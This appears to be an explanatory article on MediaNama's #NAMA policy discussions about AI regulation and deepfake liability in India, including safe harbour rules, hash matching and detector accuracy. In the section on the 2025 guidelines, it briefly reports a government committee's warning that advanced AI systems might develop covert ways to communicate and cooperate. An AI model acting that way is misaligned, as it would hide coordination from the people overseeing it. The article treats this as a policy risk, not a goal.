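# MediaNama's #NAMA discussions on AI regulation, deepfakes and copyright in India

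## What MediaNama is and how its discussions work

MediaNama is an Indian online publication that covers technology policy and digital business. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who had earlier edited the trade site ContentSutra, founded it in 2008 and still edits it, and Mixed Bag Media publishes it. MediaNama also holds discussions under the label #NAMA, in which lawyers, researchers, company executives, campaigners and former officials debate a policy question, and it then publishes much of what they said. It has taken up three disputes over artificial intelligence in India: whether to regulate the technology itself or only its uses, who should be held responsible for deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not), and whether developers may train AI models on copyrighted work.

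Publishing Next, a conference for the publishing trade, describes MediaNama's readers as industry decision-makers, "policy wonks", entrepreneurs and investors. Many of them work under the rules being discussed. MediaNama says in the footer of *#NAMA*, its report on a 2021 discussion, that its mission is to "help build a digital ecosystem which is open, fair ...". These are policy goals, and MediaNama argues for positions as well as reporting them. For instance, it published a piece on why it disagreed with a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India who wanted self-regulation in financial technology.

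Pahwa is best known for leading SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all sites alike and not make some cheaper to reach than others. Its most famous target was Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for giving phone users a selection of websites free of data charges. According to Asia Society's *Nikhil Pahwa (Class of 2019)*, over a million people took part and the campaign led to the end of Free Basics in India. The same profile calls it the largest grassroots campaign in Indian history, which seems doubtful given the Salt March. Pahwa co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, in 2016 and left it in 2018. He now teaches professionals to build with AI and briefs leadership teams on what it means for their industries, according to his website biography.

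### How a discussion runs

MediaNama has held discussions on AI since at least 2017. Among them are:

- **5 October 2017, Bangalore.** #NAMAprivacy, a conference on privacy in the context of AI, connected devices and consent. Deep (2017), in *#NAMAprivacy*, listed the supporters as Google, Amazon, Mozilla, the Internet Society (ISOC), the cloud company E2E Networks and the internet company Info Edge.
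- **28 January 2021, online.** "Impact of Data Policies on Artificial Intelligence". Facebook, Microsoft and the online retailer Flipkart supported it.
- **17 January 2024.** "Deep Fakes and Democracy", with support from Meta and Google, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to India’s democracy but also video KYC*.

About a week before the 2021 event, for example, MediaNama (2021) announced the speakers and timetable: 15 minutes for check-in, 30 minutes of opening remarks from Rahul Panicker of the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then a 75-minute session on data and its uses. People could apply to attend, so MediaNama could choose the audience.

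Speakers talk on the record, and MediaNama names them, gives their employers and quotes them at length. According to a note in the 2021 report, the editors edited all the quotes for clarity and brevity. The reports are therefore not transcripts, and editing for brevity tends to remove a speaker's hedges. Neither the 2017 nor the 2021 report names the moderator, whose part in the 2017 report appears only in phrases such as "Asked which needed to be regulated".

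The 2021 report on regulation quotes six people. Two ran companies that supply credit information to lenders, Panicker came from a research institute, and the other three came from civil society: the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), and Tattle, which describes its work as civic technology. Deep also quoted six people in 2017, two of them from CIS. Neither article quotes a serving official or anyone from a sponsor. The January 2024 panel included a former official, Rakesh Maheshwari, who had been a senior director at the ministry that writes India's rules for online platforms. As a former official, he could explain the reasoning behind the ministry's rules but could not make commitments on its behalf.

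The discussions draw on a fairly small group of people and organisations. CIS supplied speakers in 2017 and 2021, and was also the "community partner" for the 2021 event. Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle spoke in 2021 and 2024. The arguments are informed and the participants know each other's positions, but agreement among them is weak evidence of wider agreement.

What MediaNama publishes after a discussion varies. In 2017 it published notes in parts, the second thirteen days after the conference. In 2021 it put "Key Takeaways" at the top of the article and marked some disagreements below with the word "Counterpoint". After the 2024 discussion it issued a report with recommendations to companies and to the Election Commission, and Pahwa posted a separate note. The takeaways and recommendations call for more caution than the quotations, because the editors write them and the speakers are responsible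 only for their own words. For example, the first takeaway in 2021 was that speakers "largely agreed" on regulating applications rather than the technology, but two of the six people quoted wanted rules to apply before any application existed.

### The law behind the arguments

When speakers discuss platforms, they often assume some knowledge of the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Under the Act, a service that stores or carries other people's content, such as a social network or a video host, is an "intermediary". Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, provided it meets certain conditions. This protection is usually called safe harbour.

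MeitY sets out many of the conditions as "due diligence" requirements in the IT Rules of 2021, which it has amended several times. Some are clerical. For example, SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) describes a requirement from the February 2026 amendment that platforms send users certain information in clear and simple language at least once every three months. The duty to remove unlawful content has far more serious consequences.

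Suppose a user uploads an unlawful video to a large video site without the company's knowledge. As long as the company has kept up its due diligence, section 79 protects it, and anyone the video harms must pursue the uploader. If a court then orders the video's removal, or the government sends the company a notification, the company has three hours to take it down. The limit was 36 hours until the government shortened it in February 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) records. If the company misses the deadline, it can lose its section 79 protection, known as safe harbour, and the victim or the police can pursue it along with the uploader.

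If a company loses safe harbour, someone must still show that it broke a law by hosting the video. But a company with hundreds of millions of users is reluctant to test that in court. It also risks more by leaving up an unlawful video than by removing a lawful one, since a wrongful removal mostly hurts the uploader. A three-hour deadline barely gives a lawyer time to read the order. Companies are therefore likely to remove videos before properly considering whether they are lawful, which is why free speech advocates and people who run platforms often agree on this issue.

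However, the government's Digital India programme also announced changes to Rule 3(1)(d), which deals with these removals, effective 15 November 2025. The stated purpose was to make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable". The much shorter deadline followed three months later.

It is less clear whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, since it composes its answers and does not simply store what a user has written. The government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that this depends on the service's nature and functions, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That leaves each AI company to judge its own status, and a court may later disagree.

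MeitY also issues advisories. It makes rules under powers that the IT Act gives it, while an advisory is a letter telling companies how the ministry expects them to act. In the example, the video site might receive no order about any particular video, only a letter urging platforms to deal quickly with videos of that kind. Under the rules as they stood in early 2026, ignoring the letter had no formal consequence. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* explains that no rule tied obedience to safe harbour, so platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control*, is probably closer to how companies behaved. It argues that advisories on subjects such as deepfakes and elections worked in a "legally ambiguous parallel space", and that companies that followed them did so to manage risk. Companies had reason to be cautious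 because the ministry that sends the advisories also writes the rules.

In March 2026 MeitY published a draft that would close this gap. A new Rule 3(4) would make compliance with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, guidelines and similar documents part of due diligence, so a platform that ignored one could lose safe harbour. The explanatory text, which TaxGuru reposted, describes the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural". That is hard to accept, because the draft would create a new duty if companies could ignore advisories without penalty under the old rules.

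The objections concerned the source of the ministry's authority. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, argued in its *GNI Statement on India’s Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* that such papers have no independent legal force and that the draft removes the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference. ThePrint reported a related argument from the Internet Freedom Foundation, which Pahwa helped found, that the IT Act's rule-making powers do not extend to binding instruments of this kind. MeitY's best reply is presumably that an advisory takes days while an amendment takes months, but that speed is only a reason to issue advisories, not to make them binding.

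### Who pays for the discussions

Safe harbour makes the list of sponsors look less incidental. Meta and Google, which both host users' videos in India on a very large scale, supported a discussion of deepfakes when platforms' liability for deepfakes was unsettled. Facebook, Microsoft and Flipkart, whose businesses depend on data, supported the 2021 discussion, which MediaNama framed around two pending data measures, the Personal Data Protection Bill and the Non-Personal Data Framework.

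A sponsor can influence a discussion without editing the write-up. It could affect who is on the panel or which question they discuss, and "should platforms lose safe harbour over deepfakes?" would lead to a different discussion from "how much do platforms earn from deepfakes?" An organiser who hopes for support again next year may also avoid certain subjects without being asked. The 2017 and 2021 reports contain no sign of such influence, but it would leave little evidence.

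Disclosure deals with part of the problem. MediaNama names its sponsors near the top of both reports, so readers know to examine closely any argument that favours them. The 2021 disclosure is a single sentence that omits the sums and whether the companies had a say in topics or speakers. Adding those details would be easy and would help. Even with full disclosure, though, readers can't weigh the arguments of speakers who were never invited.

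MediaNama's public statement on editorial independence, *Disclosure Statement*, covers Pahwa's personal investments, some of which are in technology start-ups. He promises to stay out of editorial decisions on any company in which he has a significant direct holding, and to leave those articles to the managing editor or the editorial team. The rule is sensible, but he neither names the companies nor defines "significant". The statement does not mention event sponsorship or advisory roles. Pahwa (2025), his CV, lists two advisory roles, with Saka Ventures in New York and Clairva.ai in Singapore. According to the same CV, MediaNama's events have reached over 15,000 people, so they are a substantial part of its work.

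The broader criticism comes from Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit. In BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026), they argued that Big Tech has always shaped the agenda of digital governance, and that public accountability tends to be an afterthought to the market's concerns. They were talking about the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, not about MediaNama. Company funding is common at such events. The India Internet Governance Forum's 2024 proceedings list Meta and the gaming company Zupee as supporters, alongside the National Internet Exchange of India and a government computing centre. This is some defence of MediaNama, but it also strengthens the general complaint, because if Meta helps to fund many of the discussions about the duties of companies like Meta, readers have few unsponsored discussions to compare them with.

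Much of the published coverage of these discussions was unwelcome to their sponsors. At the event that Microsoft supported in 2021, Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 named Microsoft among the companies that had promised for years to regulate themselves and then begged for regulation within two weeks of a political upheaval. MediaNama published her words as a block quotation. After the 2024 discussion, according to Biometric Update, MediaNama recommended that AI companies make their output detectable and that social networks take deepfakes down or limit their spread, measures that would cost Meta and Google money.

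Three days after the event, Pahwa's *Deepfakes and elections* (2024) concluded that "holding safe harbor to ransom is thus not the right approach". This was the most convenient statement for the sponsors, and Meta and Google would have welcomed it. But Pahwa was a digital-rights campaigner who had already beaten Facebook over Free Basics, and he could plausibly have reached this view without their influence. He argued that platforms cannot detect deepfakes with certainty because they re-encode whatever users upload, a technical claim that an engineer can check without knowing who sponsored the discussion.

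## Whether to regulate AI itself or its uses

The longest-running of the three disputes is about what a law on AI should apply to. A government could regulate the technology itself, for example by requiring developers to get a licence for each model, or it could regulate only particular uses, such as lending or policing.

Speakers were already debating this at #NAMAprivacy in October 2017, when the main worry was opaque algorithms, whose results even their makers can struggle to explain. Pranesh Prakash of CIS wanted to judge an algorithm's fairness by its outcomes rather than its inner workings, but he would have barred "black box" algorithms from lending and the courts. His colleague Sunil Abraham proposed a discrimination impact assessment, in which a company would have to show before launch that it had checked whether its algorithm affected, for example, upper-caste and lower-caste people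 differently, much as a dam builder has to study the effect on a forest. Alok Prasanna Kumar of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy thought the law should govern the people and institutions that make and use algorithms, because legal rules could never separate good algorithms from bad ones.

Asked whether to regulate the input, the process or the outcome, Beni Chugh of the IFMR Research Foundation answered "a very sad all of the above", according to Deep. Her example of an input was caste data, which is very hard to keep out of use once a company has collected it. Akash Mahajan of the security firm Appsecco said "Policy is awesome. Enforcement is not", and doubted that much of this would work in practice.

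### The six positions in 2021

When MediaNama returned to the question on 28 January 2021, India had no data protection law and ChatGPT's release was almost two years off. The speakers were mostly thinking of single-purpose systems, such as those for facial recognition or credit scoring.

Rahul Panicker of Wadhwani AI wanted to regulate applications of AI. He argued that governments regulate medicines, chemical weapons and clothing dyes rather than chemistry itself, because the risk and the regulator's expertise both depend on the application. The same kind of image-recognition network can read medical scans, sort people by race or spot traffic violations. He wanted standards for the medical system and much lighter ones for the traffic system, and he thought that probably nobody should ever build the racial classifier.

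He also accepted that regulators would miss some harms, as they had with leaded petrol. He proposed post-market surveillance, which requires a developer to keep monitoring a product after release and correct the harms it finds.

Vidushi Marda of ARTICLE 19 replied that this starts too late, since "the seeds of harm" can enter at the design, development or pilot stage. She did not reject rules for particular uses, but wanted them to cover every stage of building a system. The chemistry comparison supports her view, because drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, and governments restrict some chemicals because they can easily be made into nerve agents. The comparison therefore implies regulating development too, at least for dangerous uses.

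Arindrajit Basu of CIS went further and asked for a general AI law that would set certain principles before any use appeared. One was the precautionary principle from international environmental law, under which a measure should not go ahead if scientists cannot pinpoint its risks. His example was a facial recognition system in Lucknow, which the police claimed would send a distress signal when it detected fear in a woman's face. Basu would have regulated the data first, then the algorithm, then how the police used the system. The precautionary principle seems right for Lucknow, where the science was doubtful and the police could arrest people. But it is much too strict as a rule for all AI, because nobody can pinpoint every risk of a medical scanner either, and delaying one could harm patients.

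Meghna Suryakumar, who runs the credit information company Crediwatch, saw no need for a new AI law. She argued that the Reserve Bank of India already had rules on handling borrowers' information that predated lenders' use of AI, and that an AI law would soon be outdated because the next worry might be virtual reality. She wanted a data protection law first, and then bans on any uses that proved illegitimate.

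According to MediaNama, Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle disputed this, saying that the RBI's guidelines, especially those for non-bank lenders, did not restrict credit scoring or judging borrowers by their behaviour. The Personal Data Protection Bill then before Parliament would not have helped much, since it exempted credit scoring and debt recovery from its consent rules.

Abhishek Agarwal of CreditVidya, another credit company, was mainly worried about cost. He thought copying the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, would be "devastating" for a country with India's income per head. He and Suryakumar both had a commercial interest in light rules for lenders' data. They could still be right, but that interest makes Prabhakar's correction more important.

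### What each position would require of a lender

Suppose a non-bank lender offers small loans through a phone app to people with no credit history. It trains a model on past borrowers' phone habits, and the model rejects an applicant because her habits resemble those of people who defaulted. None of the speakers worked through a case like this, but their positions imply quite different duties.

| Speaker | What the lender would have to do |
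|---|---|
| Panicker | Meet standards for lending software, then monitor the model after launch |
| Marda | Answer for its choice of data and design, and for the pilot, before launch |
| Basu | Justify using phone data at all, and hold back if the risks are unclear |
| Suryakumar | Follow the RBI's data rules, and a data protection law once there is one |
| Prabhakar | Observe limits on behavioural scoring, if regulators closed the gap she described |
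| Agarwal | Follow rules written for India and cheaper than the GDPR |

Suryakumar and Prabhakar were partly talking about different things. Suryakumar's rules protect the information, while Prabhakar was asking what a lender may conclude from it, which is what matters to the applicant. The lender could collect the data for a legitimate purpose, store it securely, delete it on time and still refuse the applicant over her phone habits.

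Panicker and Basu disagree about whether the lender should be allowed to launch the model before knowing how it treats different groups. Monitoring after launch works less well for lending models than for drugs. A patient who reacts badly to a pill can tell a doctor, but a refused applicant rarely learns why they were refused. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, because it only sees defaults among its borrowers. The model could therefore look accurate in the lender's records while turning away thousands of good borrowers from one community.

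To find that out, the lender would have to compare refusal rates between groups, as Abraham's assessment would require. But it would need to know applicants' caste, and Chugh suggested in 2017 that India might bar companies from collecting caste data. A regulator can't fully satisfy both. It could perhaps let an outside auditor hold the sensitive data, though no speaker proposed that.

Precaution can also shut people out of credit, since applicants get no loan while a lender waits for certainty. Chugh pointed out that new kinds of data had brought credit to people whom lenders used to leave out, though she also feared "excluding the excluded once more". For small loans, an assessment before launch and a check on refusals afterwards seems the best combination of the speakers' suggestions. It would catch the most likely harm without requiring the lender to foresee every problem, although Agarwal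 could fairly ask how much it would cost a start-up.

### Self-regulation

The speakers also disagreed about how far companies could regulate themselves. Panicker saw a lot of room for self-regulation "within defined norms", with records, periodic reports and audits. Marda objected that self-regulation lets people in power decide how they will act, so it does little for anyone without power. MediaNama concluded that self-regulation might be enough for low-risk applications.

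Some of this disagreement is about words. *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), distinguishes self-regulation, where firms agree to follow a set of rules, from co-regulation, where the government helps to develop, endorse or apply the standards. Panicker's version, which requires firms to file reports and pass audits, is close to co-regulation. Marda's objection applies most strongly to firms that write their own rules and judge their own compliance.

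Mohanty and Sahu nevertheless recommended self-regulation for the next six to twelve months. They thought binding rules were premature, and they advised against co-regulation until it had worked in other fields, partly because the government had rejected several such proposals from the online gaming industry. Their interviewees also said that voluntary frameworks suit start-ups because they are "low-effort promises" that signal seriousness to the market, but Marda could have used the same phrase to argue against self-regulation. Mohanty and Sahu also quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that no industry had ever "successfully regulated itself entirely", which is close to what Marda had said about Microsoft.

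Voluntary rules are weakest in cases like this applicant's. If the lender promised not to score phone habits, the promise would cost it money whenever a rival didn't make the same one, and the applicant couldn't enforce it.

### The advisories of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 MeitY tried something close to licensing. Its advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), let platforms offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Platforms also had to label the output as possibly unreliable, prevent bias and threats to elections, and report back within 15 days. This followed up a December 2023 letter about deepfakes. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connected the March advisory to an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini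 had given a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, shortly before a national election.

This was a fairly pure case of regulating the technology itself. Whether a platform needed permission depended on the model's condition, and the same clause covered a film recommender and a medical adviser. MeitY gave no test for "unreliable", a gap that ISAS (2024), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, also criticised. Since every large language model makes mistakes, an official could have applied the word to any of them. The letter set out no procedure for requesting permission and no deadline for an answer. None of the six speakers in 2021 had asked for anything like this. Panicker came closest when he suggested access controls like those on defence and medical technology.

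MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later, on 15 March. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan compared the two letters and found that the ministry had dropped the permission requirement and the status report. The ministry kept the warning labels, the consent pop-up and the clause on bias. ISAS saw this as a return to self-regulation, which fairly describes the government's tone. But the new letter did not adopt Panicker's approach, because it still attached duties to unreliable models regardless of their use. It only changed the duty from asking the government for permission to warning the user.

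MeitY sent the second letter to eight large platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Google, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). It did not send the letter to small lenders that use scoring models, though such a model could harm a borrower more than a chatbot's poor answer about a politician could.

The reversal is weak evidence that anyone had persuaded the ministry to regulate uses. Mohanty and Sahu attributed it to sharp criticism, and an official suggested to them that the March letter came from another agency's influence and wasn't MeitY's own idea. They also quoted a senior MeitY official as saying publicly that the government was looking at regulating applications of AI instead of the technology. If both officials were right, the ministry already held that view and the March letter departed from it.

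### The guidelines of November 2025

The government formally adopted the position on 5 November 2025, when MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee it had appointed that July. The guidelines state that India would govern applications through each sector's regulators and not "regulate the underlying technology itself". The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage".

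One of the committee's examples fits Panicker's view. An AI model that reads radiology images might also reveal the sex of a foetus, which people could use for illegal sex selection. The committee wanted a review of the existing law on prenatal diagnosis and did not propose a new law on image models.

Suryakumar also got much of what she had wanted. The RBI and the finance ministry would apply the framework to lenders, and Parliament had passed a data protection law in August 2023, although the committee noted that the law's rules were still pending. As Basu had proposed, the committee set out general principles in advance of particular uses, but their content went against his proposal. One of the seven, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal, which is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle.

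Marda's concern appears in the principle that developers should design and test systems to produce fair results. But the committee relied mostly on voluntary measures, some of which regulators might later make compulsory. It suggested that high-risk uses in health or finance might need extra safeguards, and favoured graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and the care it took.

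The committee's most useful proposal for the refused applicant is probably that every organisation using AI should offer a complaints procedure, though she would still have to suspect that something had gone wrong. The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. This resembles Panicker's post-market surveillance, except that reporting would be voluntary, and lenders could not report wrongful refusals they never noticed.

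The plan is least convincing for models with no single use. The committee listed loss of control among the risks of AI, and warned that advanced systems might develop covert ways to communicate and cooperate. No sectoral regulator is obviously responsible for that risk. A banking regulator can examine a bank's chatbot and a health regulator can examine a hospital's, but the same model may power both, and a flaw in it is neither a banking matter nor a medical one. The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate the regulators and an AI Safety Institute to advise them, but left enforcement powers with the sectoral regulators. Panicker's approach left a much smaller gap in 2021, when most systems were built for one task.

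Others found the guidelines too soft even within sectors. *AI regulation in India needs teeth, enforcement of clear laws, experts say* (Patel, 2025), published nine days after the release, reports that speakers at a panel asked for concrete rules in critical fields such as healthcare. The government later set up the expert committee that advises on carrying out the guidelines. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists three industry associations and two academics among the committee's members, which is unlikely to have eased Marda's concern about who decides.

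### The planned AI law

Within a year the government had changed its mind about needing a law. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused mainly on safety and deepfakes. He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he told a summit in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported.

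The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which also mentioned global concern about AI and encryption. This is an awkward reason for a government that regulates only uses. If a new model can disrupt the plan before anyone has applied it to lending or medicine, the ministry is worried partly about the model's capabilities. The law might therefore place duties on developers, as Basu and Marda wanted, or it might deal mainly with deepfakes, which are a use.

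Vaishnaw has said he wants a "techno-legal solution", meaning software should enforce some of the rules. The 2025 committee gave the example of a system, first used in finance, that releases personal data only with a digital token of the person's consent. Such a system could stop the lender's app from taking phone data without permission, but it could not stop the lender from drawing an unfair conclusion from data the applicant had agreed to share, so Prabhakar's gap would remain.

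### Whether the discussions influenced policy

Panicker's 2021 argument is very similar to the government's 2025 position, but the guidelines would probably read much the same without it, because many other people made similar arguments. Google had asked India for risk-based rules "focused on use cases", and Mohanty and Sahu found that several companies supported this approach. Carnegie India (2023) held a closed-door discussion of the same dispute, using the terms "vertical" regulation (rules for one sector or application) and "horizontal" regulation (rules for AI in general).

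The documents show no link either. The 2025 committee credited its seven principles to an RBI committee, which had written them for the financial sector. Mohanty and Sahu drew on seventeen anonymous interviews and on public and private discussions, and their main text never mentions MediaNama. A citation in the endnotes would show only that they had read one of its reports. It is also unclear whether any #NAMA discussion covered the March advisories or the guidelines, which were the two best opportunities to affect general AI policy.

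Other organisers had a more direct route to the government. After the March advisories, the technology community Hasgeek held an online roundtable and promised to share the findings with MeitY, according to Hasgeek's *How will AI regulations impact startups and independent developers?* (2024). MediaNama's report of the 2021 discussion contains no such promise, but its speakers did take their views elsewhere. Prabhakar, for example, joined a panel on the draft guidelines in February 2025, which Internet Society's *Manthan* advertised as a way to encourage formal submissions to the government. If her point about behavioural credit scoring ever reaches the RBI, it could easily get there that way, and nobody would be able to tell how much the earlier #NAMA discussion had helped.

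## Deepfakes, elections and the liability of platforms

In the months before India's general election, due in April and May 2024, MeitY pressed platforms hard over deepfakes. On 26 December 2023 it sent an advisory to all intermediaries, with the stated aim of "100% compliance". According to MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, the advisory required platforms to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and to remind users at every login what content was prohibited. Platforms that did not comply would lose safe harbour.

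The rule behind the advisory was milder. Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules already required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep users from posting eleven kinds of prohibited content, according to Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023). A platform that misses thousands of fakes may still have made reasonable efforts, even though it has not reached 100%.

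Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, took the stricter view. He threatened to block platforms that took a "casual approach" and said that removing deepfakes on a "best effort" basis was not enough, according to Biometric Update's *India threatens to block platforms for spreading deepfakes ahead of elections*. MediaNama held its online discussion, "Deep Fakes and Democracy", the same week, on 17 January 2024.

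### What the speakers said

Gautham Koorma, a researcher at the UC Berkeley School of Information, discussed detection, and Shivam Shankar Singh, a political campaign consultant, discussed enforcement. Saikat Datta, who runs the policy advisory firm DeepStrat, was more worried about fraud than elections. Indian banks and payment firms can check a new customer's identity over a video call, and he thought deepfakes threatened that whole system. Koorma saw some promise in biometric checks, but expected people to break those too.

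Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM, said his team leaves satire alone, but that some accounts calling themselves satirical are really "political shields" for a party's message. He said people also remove the label from honest jokes and pass them on as real. This matters for liability because platforms can at best use a detector to find out whether AI made a video, not whether it is a joke or whether viewers will recognize it as one.

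Biometric Update lists Rakesh Maheshwari and Tarunima Prabhakar among the speakers but quotes neither. A quote from Maheshwari would have been useful, because as a former MeitY official he could have explained what the ministry thought "100%" meant.

### Why platforms lose track of known fakes

A platform can compare hashes to recognise a fake it has seen before. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. With an exact hash, such as SHA-256, identical files always give the same hash, but even the smallest change to a file gives a completely different one.

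Koorma's point was that platforms transcode what users upload, meaning they re-encode it in their own formats and sizes. Suppose a video site has put the exact hash of a faked speech on its list of known fakes:

1. A user posts the same fake on another social network.
2. The network re-encodes it. The video looks the same, but the bytes of the file are different.
3. Someone downloads that copy and uploads it to the video site.
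4. The site computes the hash, finds no match on its list and lets the video through.

Perceptual hashes avoid much of this problem because they describe roughly what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks a frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. Re-encoding might change two or three of them. The platform counts the bits that differ and treats, say, ten or fewer as a match.

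Someone trying to get past a perceptual hash usually has to crop the video, mirror it or add a border. The platform can respond by accepting looser matches, but then it starts to catch legitimate videos. Deepfakes make this problem worse, because many change only the mouth and voice in a real interview. The fake and the original look almost identical on a grid of 64 squares, so a platform that matches loosely may remove the original too.

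Pahwa, who reported Koorma's point, wrote that comparing hashes can become a "fruitless exercise" after minor changes to a clip. This is right for exact hashes but too strong for perceptual ones, which would still catch many people who simply repost a clip. But neither kind is 100% accurate, and his argument depends only on that.

### How good the detectors are

Hashes cannot catch a new fake because there is nothing to compare it with. To catch one, a platform needs a detector, a model that looks for signs of AI in the audio or image itself. MediaNama's report on the discussion noted that audio detectors with 90% accuracy in the laboratory do worse on clips from social media, according to Biometric Update.

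Even the laboratory figure is poor for a large platform. Suppose a platform checks a million audio clips, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake clips. The detector catches 900 fakes and misses 100, but it also flags 99,900 real clips. If the platform removed everything flagged, more than 99% of the clips it removed would be real.

Later evidence is not much more encouraging. In an article for ThePrint on the 2024 election, a team that runs a tipline for suspect content said that detection tools struggled with AI speech mixed with noise or music. Shaikh (2025), in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes*, reported that detection tools were still inconsistent across languages, a serious weakness in India. *SocialDF*, a 2025 paper introducing a dataset of social media deepfakes, found existing systems weak at separating harmless deepfakes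 from manipulative ones, a problem similar to the one Jacob raised about satire.

MediaNama's report called for more funding for detection, and some has since been provided. By July 2026 the government had approved 13 projects, including Saakshya, a detection framework from two Indian Institutes of Technology, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026).

### Dropped cases and the Election Commission

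Singh focused more on the people who make and spread deepfakes than on platforms. He said the Election Commission had filed only a few disinformation cases against politicians, and that these were usually withdrawn, depending on who had won. "These files just don't go anywhere after the election is done," he said. Politicians who had handed out cash and liquor with few legal consequences had little reason to fear a case over a deepfake. He also said parties send the Commission more complaints than it can handle. Pahwa concluded that passing the problem to platforms was easier for the state, because then "it's not the ECs problem anymore".

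The Election Commission of India's own figures look better than this. During the 2024 campaign, it counted about 425 major complaints from parties and candidates and said it had acted on or disposed of 400. That is not a large number of complaints, but the Commission decided which ones were major, and "disposed of" may mean very little. In the state elections of spring 2026, its portal received over 323,000 complaints, and 96% were resolved within 100 minutes, according to New Kerala's *ECI Cracks Down on AI Election Content, Removes 11,000 Posts* (2026). The volume supports Singh, while the speed suggests either a well-run system or a loose definition of "resolved". Neither set of figures covers what happened to cases after the vote, which was his main criticism.

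### Pahwa's argument, and whether reasonable effort answers it

Two weeks before the event, in *The real problem with AI fakery*, Pahwa (2024) had argued more fully against making safe harbour depend on detection. He wrote that "no platform can survive the ensuing liability" if it has to answer for every fake it misses. He also feared that the spread of deepfakes on WhatsApp and Signal would lead to pressure to remove end-to-end encryption, which keeps those services from reading users' messages.

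This is a good argument against demanding 100% compliance. Every large platform would be in breach all the time, and the ministry could choose whom to punish.

Imperfect detection isn't a good argument against a duty to make a reasonable effort. Banks have to check for money laundering, and nobody calls that duty unfair because they miss some cases. A platform could keep safe harbour if it ran sensible checks and acted quickly on complaints, even when a fake got through. Pahwa seems to have agreed, because the same article says that platforms should have to remove deepfakes on a "best efforts" basis. In his note after the event, he left this out and concluded from imperfect detection that safe harbour should be left alone, which Koorma's evidence doesn't support.

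A softer duty of reasonable effort still has problems. Somebody has to decide what was reasonable, probably after a fake has gone viral, when any missed video looks like negligence. A cautious platform will therefore still remove too much, though perhaps less than under a strict rule. It is also unclear what reasonable effort means for an encrypted service that can't see the content it carries.

Pahwa also complained that the emerging rules would penalise platforms but not the makers of deepfakes. *India's deepfake fix*, by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, later made much the same criticism of the 2025 draft rules. The complaint is slightly overstated, because the December advisory told platforms to warn users about penalties under existing criminal law. Singh's evidence suggests that the penalties existed but the authorities rarely pursued them. If so, imposing duties on platforms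 would not fix the lack of enforcement.

### Do the report's recommendations fit its findings?

Besides measures to make AI output detectable and limit the spread of deepfakes, MediaNama's report recommended that AI companies restrict the creation of some kinds of content and change their terms so that they don't profit from disinformation. It suggested that the Election Commission could ban parties from using deepfakes during the election, and that digital fingerprinting could become mandatory. It also called for more media literacy.

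The ban fits the findings because a party knows whether it made a video and can obey without a detector. Enforcement would be difficult. Pahwa noted that parties spread disinformation through surrogates, and Singh had just explained that little happens to politicians who are caught. A complete ban would also prohibit uses that Pahwa had praised two weeks earlier, such as campaigning in several languages.

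Mandatory fingerprinting is harder to defend. Biometric Update does not explain what the report meant by the term. If it meant a list of hashes of known fakes, Koorma had described how copies escape it. If it meant a hidden mark that the AI tool adds to its output, the report warned that bad actors can remove watermarks, and the makers of the worst fakes would be the first to do so. Marks could still help honest users, for example by letting a party prove that a clip came from its studio.

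The Election Commission did not adopt the ban. On 6 May 2024, more than two weeks after voting began, it told parties to remove fake content within three hours of noticing it (Election Commission of India, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). According to BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal*, it also told parties not to publish deepfakes that broke existing rules, but did not stop them from using AI. By April 2026 it was requiring parties to label synthetic campaign material.

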